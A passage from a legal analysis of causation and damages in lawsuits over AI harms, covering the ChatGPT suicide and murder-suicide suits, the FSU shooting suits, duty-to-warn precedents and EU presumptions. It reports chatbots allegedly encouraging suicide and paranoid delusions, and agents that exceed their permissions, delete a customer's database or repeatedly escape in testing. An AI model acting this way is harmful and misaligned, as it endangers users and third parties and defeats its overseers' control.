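The complaint uses several arguments to keep Adam's own decision from ending the case:

- **The suicide was the risk itself.** ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm. The parents say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced this rule with an instruction to "never change or quit the conversation", and that in February 2025 it took suicide off its list of prohibited content. If a company removes a safeguard against suicide, it can hardly call a suicide an unrelated consequence.
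- **OpenAI could see the danger.** Its moderation software allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. The parents add that OpenAI did block requests for copyrighted material automatically.
- **His choice was not independent.** They allege that OpenAI designed the model to create emotional dependence and that this drew him away from people who could have helped. If a doctor agreed that the dependence had overwhelmed his self-control, the *Tate* exception for uncontrollable impulses might apply.

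The exception for intentional wrongs fits less well. The parents call OpenAI's design choices deliberate, but deciding to keep users talking is different from intending to distress them. None of the complaint's seven claims is for an intentional tort.

Inconsistent dates also weaken the complaint. It says in one place that OpenAI replaced the refusal rule in May 2024 and in another that the rule lasted until February 2025. The parents point out that Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, with ten times as many messages about self-harm. If OpenAI had already dropped the rule before he started using ChatGPT, the increase is weaker evidence that removing it made him worse, and his illness could have been getting worse anyway.

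OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It cited the chatbot's many referrals to help and said that Adam had described recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used ChatGPT, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported. According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), OpenAI also pointed to messages in which he said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

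OpenAI's most direct argument about proximate cause is that Adam misused the product. In its answer to the complaint, OpenAI says his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" caused or contributed to the harm, according to PC Gamer, citing The Guardian. OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. But under California law, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and the ban in OpenAI's terms is evidence that the company did foresee this use.

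The referrals to help are a better defence, because they suggest that ChatGPT acted to prevent the death. The parents reply that it was programmed to continue the conversation after mentioning help, and that it often gave no warning at all. The argument about the people Adam contacted is weaker, because someone else's failure to prevent a harm does not ordinarily excuse whoever helped cause it.

A jury could also ask how much the chatbot behaved like somebody with a duty of care. Kenneth Nally, 24, killed himself in 1979 after his church's pastors had counselled him. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist, because they were not therapists and he was not in their custody. OpenAI could compare ChatGPT to the pastors. But *Nally* concerned a failure to refer someone for help, while the Raines also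 allege that ChatGPT gave their son practical assistance with his suicide.

Earlier cases about music and suicide are also easy to distinguish from chatbot cases. In 1988 a California appeal court rejected a suit against Ozzy Osbourne by the parents of a 19-year-old who had shot himself after listening to his records. Osbourne had recorded the songs years earlier for the general public and knew nothing about that listener. A chatbot writes to one person and can take account of everything he has told it. A closer comparison may be the criminal case of Michelle Carter, who told her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide after he had hesitated. In 2019 Massachusetts's highest court upheld her manslaughter conviction, accepting that her words had caused his death even though he had killed himself.

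Some of the other families use criminal law directly. California makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can itself count as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), four of the eight suits described in a motion to coordinate the cases used this doctrine, all citing the suicide statute. The family of Zane Shamblin, 23, also cites the law on manslaughter. In Shamblin's last conversation, ChatGPT told him to "rest easy" and that he "did good", according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

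This approach would largely remove the problem with the chain of causation, since a law against encouraging suicide would be pointless if the suicide always excused the person who encouraged it. Showing that someone acted "deliberately" would be difficult, because a chatbot is not a person who can commit a crime, and OpenAI's staff may not have known about the conversation while it was happening.

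The most useful ruling for the families so far comes from Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim that the company had intentionally inflicted distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Fathom, an AI governance group, says the negligence claim survived because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the risks when they released the chatbot. The judge had to assume her allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide the case.

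### When users harm someone else

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates have sued OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes their allegations. Soelberg had been through a divorce and struggled with alcohol. ChatGPT allegedly told him he was sane, he had computer chips in his brain and enemies were trying to assassinate him. It then allegedly convinced him that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him.

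Adams's estate has to explain why a company owed a duty to a woman who was not using its product in these conversations. The law generally does not require people to protect strangers from a third person's crimes. A plaintiff can overcome this rule by showing either that the defendant made the danger worse, in which case the ordinary duty of care applies, or that a special relationship obliged the defendant to step in.

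The estate mainly takes the first approach. If ChatGPT persuaded a paranoid man that his mother was trying to kill him, an attack on her is a natural result of that belief. As in the radio case, the later violence is part of what made the conduct dangerous. OpenAI can answer that Soelberg was already delusional and might have come to suspect his mother anyway, which is partly an argument about factual causation.

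Soelberg's estate faces an extra difficulty because he committed the killing. In *Henderson v Dorset Healthcare* (2020), a woman stabbed her mother to death during a psychotic episode after a hospital trust failed to bring her back into care. The trust admitted negligence, but the UK Supreme Court rejected her claim because she had been convicted of manslaughter and the law would not compensate her for the results of her own crime. Some American states have similar rules. Soelberg was never tried, and his estate is suing over his suicide, so the rule might not apply.

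The two estates' claims could have different outcomes. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because the suit over Adams's death was already under way in a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He reasoned that whether the model's design led to Adams's death is a different question from whether it led to her son's suicide.

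Vandana Joshi sued OpenAI in May 2026 over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, including her husband, Tiru Chabba. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on guns and ammunition and on the place and time that would put the most people in danger, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Joshi is also suing Ikner for battery and wrongful death, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August, according to Cross's *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (2026).

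Joshi's complaint alleges that the unsafe condition of ChatGPT was "a substantial factor in causing the harm", according to CyberScoop. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Joshi also argues OpenAI should have realised where the combination of Ikner's questions was leading. The combination matters because each question might have looked innocent on its own, since students ask when a building is busy and hunters ask about ammunition.

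OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss one of the shooting suits. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, Joshi was contesting a separate free-speech defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

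### Therapists and gun sellers

The best-known American case on a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The campus police questioned Poddar and let him go, and nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents. He killed her in October 1969. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or ought to know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim.

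A chatbot company resembles the therapist in some ways. People tell it things in private that they tell nobody else, and it may be the only outsider able to notice a plan. It can also suspend an account or call the police. But a therapist examines one patient at a time and is trained to judge whether a threat is real.

Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a month and 100 of them are planning an attack. A filter that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags only one in 10,000 of the other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 would be genuine. If the company passed every alert to the police, it would expose thousands of harmless people to investigation. That risk is a much weaker objection to having employees read the flagged conversations first. At half an hour per conversation, about 30 full-time staff could read them all.

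Even for therapists, the duty is narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood, and he killed one within a day. The court found no duty to warn because he had not identified a particular victim. California later limited most therapists' liability to cases where a patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. In Florida, where the university shooting took place, an appeal court refused to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991, although a state statute now requires psychiatrists to report certain specific threats to the police.

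*Tarasoff* is therefore weak support for the claim that OpenAI should have warned people at the university, unless Ikner told ChatGPT what he meant to do. The case would help Adams's estate more, because her son allegedly discussed her by name or description, but the estate would still need evidence of a threat. Neither plaintiff needs *Tarasoff* for the claim that ChatGPT itself increased the danger.

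Gun sellers may be a better comparison for that claim. Under **negligent entrustment**, someone who supplies a dangerous thing can be liable for what the recipient does with it if they knew or should have known that the recipient was likely to misuse it. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), a shop in Florida sold a rifle to a man who had been drinking heavily, and he shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that a seller could be liable for selling a gun to a buyer it knew or should have known was drunk. The buyer's crime did not break the chain of causation, because the danger of such a crime was the reason not to sell to him.

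A shop loses control of a rifle it sells when the customer leaves, but a chatbot company supplies its product again with each reply and can stop at any time. That control was at issue in a San Francisco dispute in April 2026. A woman said that her former boyfriend, newly released from a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account when it first learned of the situation, though her lawyer accused it of refusing to act for months. The judge ordered the account to stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was interim and did not decide whether OpenAI was liable. But a company that has received a warning like hers would find it difficult to say later that it had no reason to suspect the user.

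The comparison is less convincing for facts that anyone could look up. ChatGPT did not give Ikner a gun, and a student at the university could have found out when the student union was crowded by going there. Courts have also distinguished between inspiring a crime and helping to plan one. In 1997 a federal appeals court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. In 2002 another federal appeals court rejected a suit against video-game makers over a school shooting in Kentucky because the killer's reaction to the games was too unusual to foresee. Joshi's case is somewhere between these two, because she alleges specific help to one user, but OpenAI did not intend the crime.

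### What the courts have decided so far

The Raine suit and the suit over Adams's death are both part of a coordinated California proceeding, under the California Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* shows that it was still in progress.

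| Case | Main ruling reported by early December 2026 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia (user's suicide) | Most claims could proceed | Motion to dismiss, later settled |
| Raine (user's suicide) | None on duty or causation | Before trial, in the coordinated group |
| Adams's estate (killing by a user) | None on duty or causation | Before trial, in the coordinated group |
| Soelberg's estate (user's suicide) | The suit could run alongside the state case | Motion to dismiss or pause, on procedure only |
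| Florida State University suits (shooting) | None on duty or causation | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss at least one |

### When the AI system acts by itself

An AI agent can do harm without any person choosing it, as when the Replit agent deleted a customer's database. A developer might argue that the agent's own decision broke the chain of causation. An AI system's lack of legal personality does not by itself defeat this argument, because in principle an intervening cause can be nonhuman, such as a freak storm.

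The argument is still weak in most cases, because a defendant usually cannot blame the thing it was supposed to control. A zoo that leaves a cage open cannot avoid liability by arguing that the tiger left on its own. If a developer releases an agent that sometimes ignores its instructions, that is the risk the developer should guard against.

Developers have a stronger argument against liability when an agent does something nobody expected, but they can still be liable if the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if the way it happened was not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but burns were an obvious danger of leaving lamps where children could reach them, so Britain's highest court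 allowed his claim.

Much therefore depends on how generally a court describes the harm. If a company tells an agent to reduce its storage costs, and the agent breaks into a supplier's system and deletes the supplier's files, the developer would say that nobody could have predicted this particular attack. The supplier would say that agents are known to exceed their permissions and that damage to other people's data is an obvious result. The *Hughes* approach favours the supplier, especially if the developer's tests had shown similar behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, California's allegation of repeated escapes in testing would make it hard for OpenAI to call another escape unforeseeable.

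California has addressed part of this problem by statute. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers both the company that built an agent and the business that runs it.

The statute does not make these defendants automatically liable. It expressly lets them raise other defences, present evidence on causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or company was at fault. The supplier in the example would still have to prove its case, and the developer could still blame the customer for giving the agent too much access. A developer can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its agent did. That is close to the argument the statute forbids, and judges will have to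 decide how to distinguish the two.

The ban also does little for the families suing OpenAI over suicides and killings. Under the statute, OpenAI can still blame the user, so it does not need to blame ChatGPT's autonomy.

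## Rules that ease the burden of proving causation

Some plaintiffs cannot prove causation because the evidence was lost or never existed. Courts and legislatures have relaxed the usual rules for a few groups of these plaintiffs. Each exception usually began with one kind of accident, and judges have been slow to extend it to others.

### Two careless hunters

On 20 November 1945 Charles Summers was hunting quail in California with two other men, Tice and Simonson. When a bird flew up between them and Summers, both men fired toward him from 75 yards away, and one pellet hit him in the eye. Both had used the same size of shot, so nobody could tell who had fired the pellet. Each man was 50% likely to have fired it, just short of what the balance of probabilities requires.

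In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California upheld a judgment against two hunters who had both fired carelessly, although Summers could not prove which of them had shot him. If each hunter could avoid liability by blaming the other, Summers would get nothing. The court therefore required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. A hunter who could not do so was liable for the whole loss. Lawyers call this rule alternative liability.

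Suppose two contractors each let an AI agent operate valves at a chemical plant, and both skip the human approval that the plant's rules require. One agent opens the wrong valve, and the escaping gas injures a worker. The control system recorded the command but not which agent sent it. Under *Summers*, the worker could recover from either contractor unless that contractor proved that the other's agent sent the command. The rule would not help her if one contractor had taken proper care, because a court has no reason to make a careful firm prove that it didn't cause the injury, and the careless firm would be only 50% likely to have caused it.

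### Market share

Judith Sindell's mother took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Years later Sindell developed a bladder tumour, which she blamed on the drug. About 200 companies had made DES, and by then nobody could tell which one had made the pills her mother took. The rule in *Summers* did not apply, because the company responsible might not be among the few she had sued.

In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created a new rule that a plaintiff who sues the makers of a "substantial share" of the drug DES does not have to show which of them supplied it. Each company pays damages in proportion to its market share, unless it proves that it could not have made the pills in question. One company avoided liability because it started making DES only after Sindell was born. In 1985 the court decided that a single maker with 10% of the national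 market did not have a substantial share. In 1988 it held that each maker owes only its own share, even if others have gone out of business.

Justice Richardson, dissenting in *Sindell*, objected that a company might have to pay for an injury it very probably did not cause. The majority replied that each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. A maker with 20% of the market would pay 20% of every award, including awards to women who had never been exposed to its pills, but would avoid paying 80% of the awards to women who had. This works because all the companies used the same formula, so a company's share of sales was a fair estimate of its share of the injuries.

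Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, argues that market-share liability would suit AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some injuries may appear only years later. Her example of a delayed injury is one caused by gene editing that relied on AI. She acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to use the rule for anything but DES.

Similar models can differ greatly in how often they injure people. Suppose companies A and B each handle half of all chatbot conversations, and A's model causes nine injuries per million conversations while B's causes one. If liability followed market share, each company would pay for five of every ten injuries, although B had caused only one. B would get little reward for building the safer model. A court could weight each share by the model's injury rate, so that A paid 90%. But a court that knew those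 rates could also find that A had probably caused any given injury, and the plaintiff might not need a special rule.

Most people who sue over a chatbot know which one they used. They have an account with one company, and its logs will usually show which version of the model answered them. Identifying the model is harder for victims who never used it, such as a hospital whose computers a criminal attacked with the help of an unknown model. The developer may have a record if the criminal used the model through the developer's own service, but there may be no record if he downloaded an openly released model and ran it on his own computer.

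Ramakrishnan points out that this gives developers a bad incentive, because the riskier way of releasing a model also makes it harder for victims to trace. He thinks negligence law partly counteracts this, since a jury may find that releasing a dangerous model openly was itself careless. Market-share liability would also counteract it, because a developer with good logs could prove that its model was not involved, while a developer without them would have to pay its share. Lior likewise expects the rule to encourage companies to keep track of their products. The court would still have to measure the market, and download counts are weak evidence of which models criminals use.

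The closest match to DES would be a single open model that many firms run unchanged on their own servers. The copies would be identical, but the victim would know who developed the model and could sue the developer instead of the firms running it.

### Increased risk

Arthur Fairchild breathed asbestos dust at more than one workplace and died in 1996 of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos almost always causes. Scientists did not know whether a single fibre had triggered it or many. His widow therefore could not show that any particular exposure had probably been responsible, and the Court of Appeal rejected her claim.

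In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and Others* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, allowed the claim. In cases like hers, a plaintiff had only to prove that a defendant had wrongly and materially increased the risk of the disease. Lord Bingham limited his ruling to cases that met six conditions. One was that every cause other than asbestos at work could be "effectively discounted". Another was that the plaintiff could not prove more because of the limits of science.

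The House of Lords then held in *Barker v. Corus UK Ltd* (2006) that each employer owed damages only in proportion to the risk it had created. Many former employers had gone out of business, so victims could not recover their full loss. Parliament reversed the ruling for mesothelioma within months, making each responsible employer liable for the full amount. Proportional liability still applies to other diseases. In 2016 the Court of Appeal approved it for a man with lung cancer who had worked with asbestos for several employers.

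The result can be severe for an employer. Enid Costello was exposed to very light levels of asbestos while working at a factory in Cheshire. The exposure raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18%, from 24 in a million to about 28. Under the relative-risk formula, there was only about a 15% chance that the factory caused her disease. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011), the UK Supreme Court nevertheless held the company fully liable for the disease.

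English courts would probably not apply *Fairchild* to someone who became psychotic after using a chatbot. In *Wilsher v Essex* (1988), a hospital carelessly gave a premature baby too much oxygen and he went blind, but four other conditions he had could also have blinded him. The House of Lords refused to infer that the oxygen caused his blindness, and the judges in *Fairchild* agreed. Psychosis also has many possible causes, including drugs, lack of sleep and inherited illness, and they work in different ways. The *Fairchild* exception might apply if doctors identified a disorder that only chatbots produce, and the plaintiff had used several careless companies' chatbots.

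### The loss of a chance

Malcolm Gregg went to his doctor with a lump under his arm. The doctor carelessly told him it was harmless, but it was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%. Because he would probably not have survived that long even with prompt treatment, he could not prove that the delay had prevented a cure. He asked for compensation for the lost chance instead.

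In *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), the House of Lords rejected the patient's claim by three votes to two. Lord Nicholls, in dissent, thought it indefensible that a patient who loses a 55% chance of recovery gets full damages while one who loses a 45% chance gets nothing. The majority worried about the consequences of changing the rule. According to the law firm CMS, Lord Phillips preferred a robust test that gives "rough justice" to one that courts might be unable to apply with confidence, and Baroness Hale feared that the change would make injury claims unpredictable and complex.

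American states disagree about whether to allow claims for a lost chance of survival. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court allowed a claim by the family of a man whose doctor had failed to order tests that might have caught his stomach cancer. The jury put his chance of survival at the time of the mistake at 37.5% and the full value of the claim for his death at $875,000, according to Quimbee's *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum*, a study guide. Multiplying the two gives $328,125. A Michigan statute bars such claims unless the lost opportunity was greater than 50%, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Stone v Williamson* (2008).

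Courts often subtract the patient's chance of survival after the mistake from the chance before it, which gives 17% for Gregg's figures. This understates the chance that the delay caused the death of a patient who died. Out of 100 patients like Gregg, 75 would die after late treatment, and 17 of those 75, or 23%, would have lived if their doctors had acted promptly. If only the families of the dead can sue, and each gets 17% of the full damages, the doctors pay the equivalent of full damages for about 13 deaths, although they caused 17.

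A chatbot could easily deprive someone of this kind of chance. Suppose a man describes the early signs of a stroke, and the chatbot tells him to sleep it off. If going to hospital at once would have raised his chance of a good recovery from 25% to 42%, he would face the same problem as Gregg. Massachusetts limited its ruling to medical malpractice, so he would have to persuade a court there to extend it to the company behind the chatbot.

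English law is more generous to claimants when the lost chance was financial and depended on what somebody else would have done. A client whose solicitor misses a filing deadline can recover the value of the lost lawsuit, even if it would probably have failed. A solicitor who relied on an AI tool to track the deadline would owe the same. Lord Nicholls also mentioned employees harmed by a carelessly inaccurate reference, who need to show only that they lost a reasonable chance of the job. An employee could use this rule if an employer wrote the reference with an AI tool and the tool invented a dismissal for theft.

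### Missing records

Courts let juries draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that evidence one side has hidden or destroyed would have hurt that side's case. An early example is *Armory v Delamirie* (1722). A chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a London goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones had been of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them.

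A company that deletes old chats on a routine schedule has usually done nothing wrong, but once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep whatever is relevant. If it loses electronic records after that point, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume the records were unfavourable to the company only if the judge finds that it meant to keep them from the other side. If the company was only careless, the judge can do no more than is needed to repair the harm to the plaintiff's case, such as letting the plaintiff tell the jury about the loss. California's standard jury instruction likewise concerns intentional concealment or destruction.

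The same duty could cover the model itself. If a developer erased a retired model after learning of a claim about it, the plaintiff could no longer test how that model would have behaved with a better safeguard. She could then ask for an adverse inference about what the test would have shown.

An ordinary adverse inference is of little use if the company never made a record, but courts have found other ways to help plaintiffs. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a man and his five-year-old son drowned in a California motel's swimming pool while nobody was watching. The motel had provided neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign that the law required in place of one. A lifeguard might have saved them, and would at least have seen what happened. The Supreme Court of California therefore required the motel to prove that its breach had not caused the deaths. The same court declined to use this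 reasoning in *Sindell*, because the evidence had been lost through the passage of time rather than the drug companies' carelessness.

The English Court of Appeal took a milder approach in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010). A shipping company should have measured the noise on its vessels but had not, so the court gave generous weight to the evidence that noise had damaged a crew member's hearing.

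These cases would fit a lawsuit against a company that lets an AI agent run important equipment without logging its actions. Logs help staff notice when something is going wrong, and they show afterwards what the agent did. The plaintiff would still need to persuade the court that a careful company would have kept logs.

### Leniency when the carelessness is clear

Gabriel Weil uses the difficulty of proving causation as an argument for strict liability. Suppose a developer skips some safety tests and its model later gives dangerous advice. To win a negligence suit, the victim has to show that the tests would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or not released it. Weil doubts that many victims could do this when nobody can trace a model's reasoning.

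Ramakrishnan replies that American judges often relax the requirement when a defendant has clearly been careless. He gives the example of plaintiffs who never received a warning. They can seldom prove that they would have obeyed one, so some courts presume that they would have. This "heeding presumption" would help the parents of Bowen Wan, the epilepsy patient, show that she would have listened to firmer advice. But they are suing in California, where courts have generally not adopted it.

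His other examples ease the burden further. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman died of a rare lung disease after a doctor prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could separate the effect of the overdose from that of a normal dose. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it. In another case, a captain refused to turn back for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. The shipowner had to pay full damages even though the sailor might well have drowned by then.

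Ramakrishnan thinks the way juries work makes this leniency possible. A jury often gives one verdict on the whole claim, without separate answers on carelessness and causation. A judge who sees strong evidence of carelessness can let a weak case on causation go to the jury. He expects this leniency to matter when an AI model may have enabled an attack on vital infrastructure, or when a child with an existing mental illness dies by suicide after talking to a chatbot.

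He uses this to argue against strict liability. If a plaintiff did not have to prove carelessness, the judge would have less reason to be lenient and might dismiss more claims for lack of causation. He admits this is speculative. The judge might also hear the same evidence of carelessness in a claim for punitive damages.

His examples fit some AI cases better than others. A missing suicide filter resembles the missing lifeguard, because such a filter is meant to prevent the harm that occurred. Skipping a week of general safety testing is a weaker basis for inferring causation, because the tests might not have concerned that harm. The leniency also depends on the judge, so a plaintiff cannot count on it when deciding whether to sue.

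### The European Union's presumptions

The EU has put its exceptions into legislation, the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. It imposes strict liability. The injured person must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, as Clyde & Co notes, but the directive helps her in two ways.

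The first rule is a duty to disclose evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company she is suing to hand over relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the company to present complex evidence in a form she can understand.

She also benefits from several presumptions, all of which the company can rebut:

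- The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose what it should, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.
- If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the plaintiff shows that what she cannot fully prove is likely.

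If the man whose pharmacy chatbot approved ibuprofen with his blood thinner had lived in Dublin and used a chatbot released in 2027, his widow could ask for the company's test results. If the company withheld them, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. Internal bleeding is an expected result of approving that combination, so the court would also presume causation. The company could rebut the presumption of causation by showing that he would have taken both drugs anyway.

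Courts in Ireland, a common-law country like England and the United States, have been cautious about relaxing the test for causation. In *Quinn v Mid-Western Health Board* (2005), lawyers for a brain-damaged child cited *Fairchild*, but the Irish Supreme Court did not relax the test for her. Irish judges will still have to apply the directive's presumptions to claims brought under it. The disclosure duty will make less difference, because Irish plaintiffs can already use discovery.

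It is unclear how much the presumption for complex cases helps plaintiffs. A German judge normally has to be convinced of a fact, so requiring a plaintiff to show only that it is likely makes a large difference there, but an Irish judge already asks only whether the fact is more likely than not. If "likely" means the same thing, an Irish plaintiff who qualifies for the presumption has already proved the fact without it. The presumption will help her only if courts accept a probability below 50%.

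Ireland and the other member states must have national laws implementing the directive in place by 9 December 2026. If a country is late, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, but may have a claim against the state.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover a business's deleted database or a job applicant's lost wages. The AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of those claims by letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, the link that worries Weil. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

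### Paying for harm that somebody else caused

Companies object that rules like these make them pay for injuries they did not cause. Greif, the owner of the Cheshire factory, had to pay in full for a death it had very probably not caused. In *Fairchild*, Lord Bingham accepted that this kind of liability was unjust, but thought it more unjust to leave the victim with nothing. His argument is persuasive when every possible culprit was careless, as with the two hunters, but weaker for chatbots, because many of the users who fall ill would have fallen ill even if no one had done anything wrong.

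The ordinary test also makes some defendants pay for harm they did not cause, as Lord Phillips observed in *Sienkiewicz*. The table compares three rules using the earlier example, in which a chatbot raises the yearly number of injuries from 20 to 30 in every 10,000 people, and a second case in which the number rises to 50 instead. In both cases, each injury costs $300,000 and the company's carelessness accounts for the whole increase.

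| Injuries per 10,000 | Harm the company caused | It pays under the ordinary test | It pays in proportion to probability | It pays in full for any increased risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise from 20 to 30 | $3 million | Nothing | $3 million | $9 million |
| Rise from 20 to 50 | $9 million | $15 million | $9 million | $15 million |

Only proportional liability makes the company pay for exactly the harm it did. In the first case, each of the 30 injured users has a 33% chance of being one of the chatbot's victims and receives $100,000. But the chatbot cost ten of them $300,000 each, so each of those ten is $200,000 short. The other twenty would have been injured anyway, and would not deserve their $100,000 if anyone could identify them. In the second case, each of the 50 gets $180,000, so the 30 real victims each get $120,000 less than under the ordinary test.

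Gregg's doctor argued that this mismatch was a reason not to compensate patients for lost chances. Lord Nicholls acknowledged the argument's "impeccable logic" but rejected it, because statistics may be the only evidence available and the patient would otherwise receive nothing.

Proportional liability has practical drawbacks too. The company must handle 30 claims to pay for ten injuries, and lawyers and experts cost about the same for each one. If the number of injuries rose only from 20 to 20.2, every injured user would have a claim worth about $3,000, which is too little to pay for an expert. The totals are also only as reliable as the relative-risk formula behind them.

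Better access to evidence avoids some of these problems because it can correct mistakes that favor either side. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Wu (2026) prefers transparency duties and disclosure to broad presumptions of fault. Disclosure would often show which model someone used or what the developer's tests had found, but it would not show how the user would have responded to a safer answer.

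## How damages are measured

A plaintiff who proves that a wrong caused her a loss normally receives compensatory damages, enough money to put her in the position she would have been in without the wrong. The jury or judge adds up the separate items of loss, and the plaintiff has to prove each one.

### Economic loss

Medical bills, nursing care, ruined property and lost wages are economic losses. Receipts and payslips establish most past losses. For future losses the court needs a forecast of how long the plaintiff would have worked, what she would have earned and what she can still earn.

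Imagine that a chatbot's careless medical advice leaves a woman unable to work, and that she would otherwise have earned $60,000 a year for 30 years. Her lost wages add up to $1.8 million. But she receives her damages now and can invest them, so the court reduces the total to its present value, the amount that would cover each year's wage if she invested it today:

Present value = 60,000/(1 + r) + 60,000/(1 + r)² + … + 60,000/(1 + r)³⁰

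Here r is the yearly return on the investment after inflation. At 2%, the present value is about $1.34 million. In 1983 the US Supreme Court indicated that federal trial judges could reasonably choose a rate between 1% and 3%. In England and Wales, a government minister sets the rate. It has been 0.5% since January 2025, which would give her about $1.67 million.

A 16-year-old has no earnings record, so experts often start from national average earnings. Women and some minorities earn less on average, which used to lower their awards. Since 2020 California has banned courts from reducing lost earnings on the basis of race, ethnicity or gender.

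### Pain, grief and death

Non-economic damages compensate for pain, distress, disability and the loss of a relative's company. English judges consult published guidelines, and the 2024 edition gives a range of £344,150 to £493,000 for the most severe brain injuries, not counting care or lost earnings. American jurors have no such guidelines and can award many times more, though the judge can reduce a figure that no reasonable jury could have reached.

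Many states cap these damages for some types of claim. In 2026, California limits non-economic damages to $470,000 for a patient injured by a careless health-care provider, or $650,000 for the family if the patient dies. The cap would probably not protect a chatbot company, so the same bad advice could cost the company far more than a doctor. Caps most reduce the value of claims by children and retired people, who have few lost wages to claim instead.

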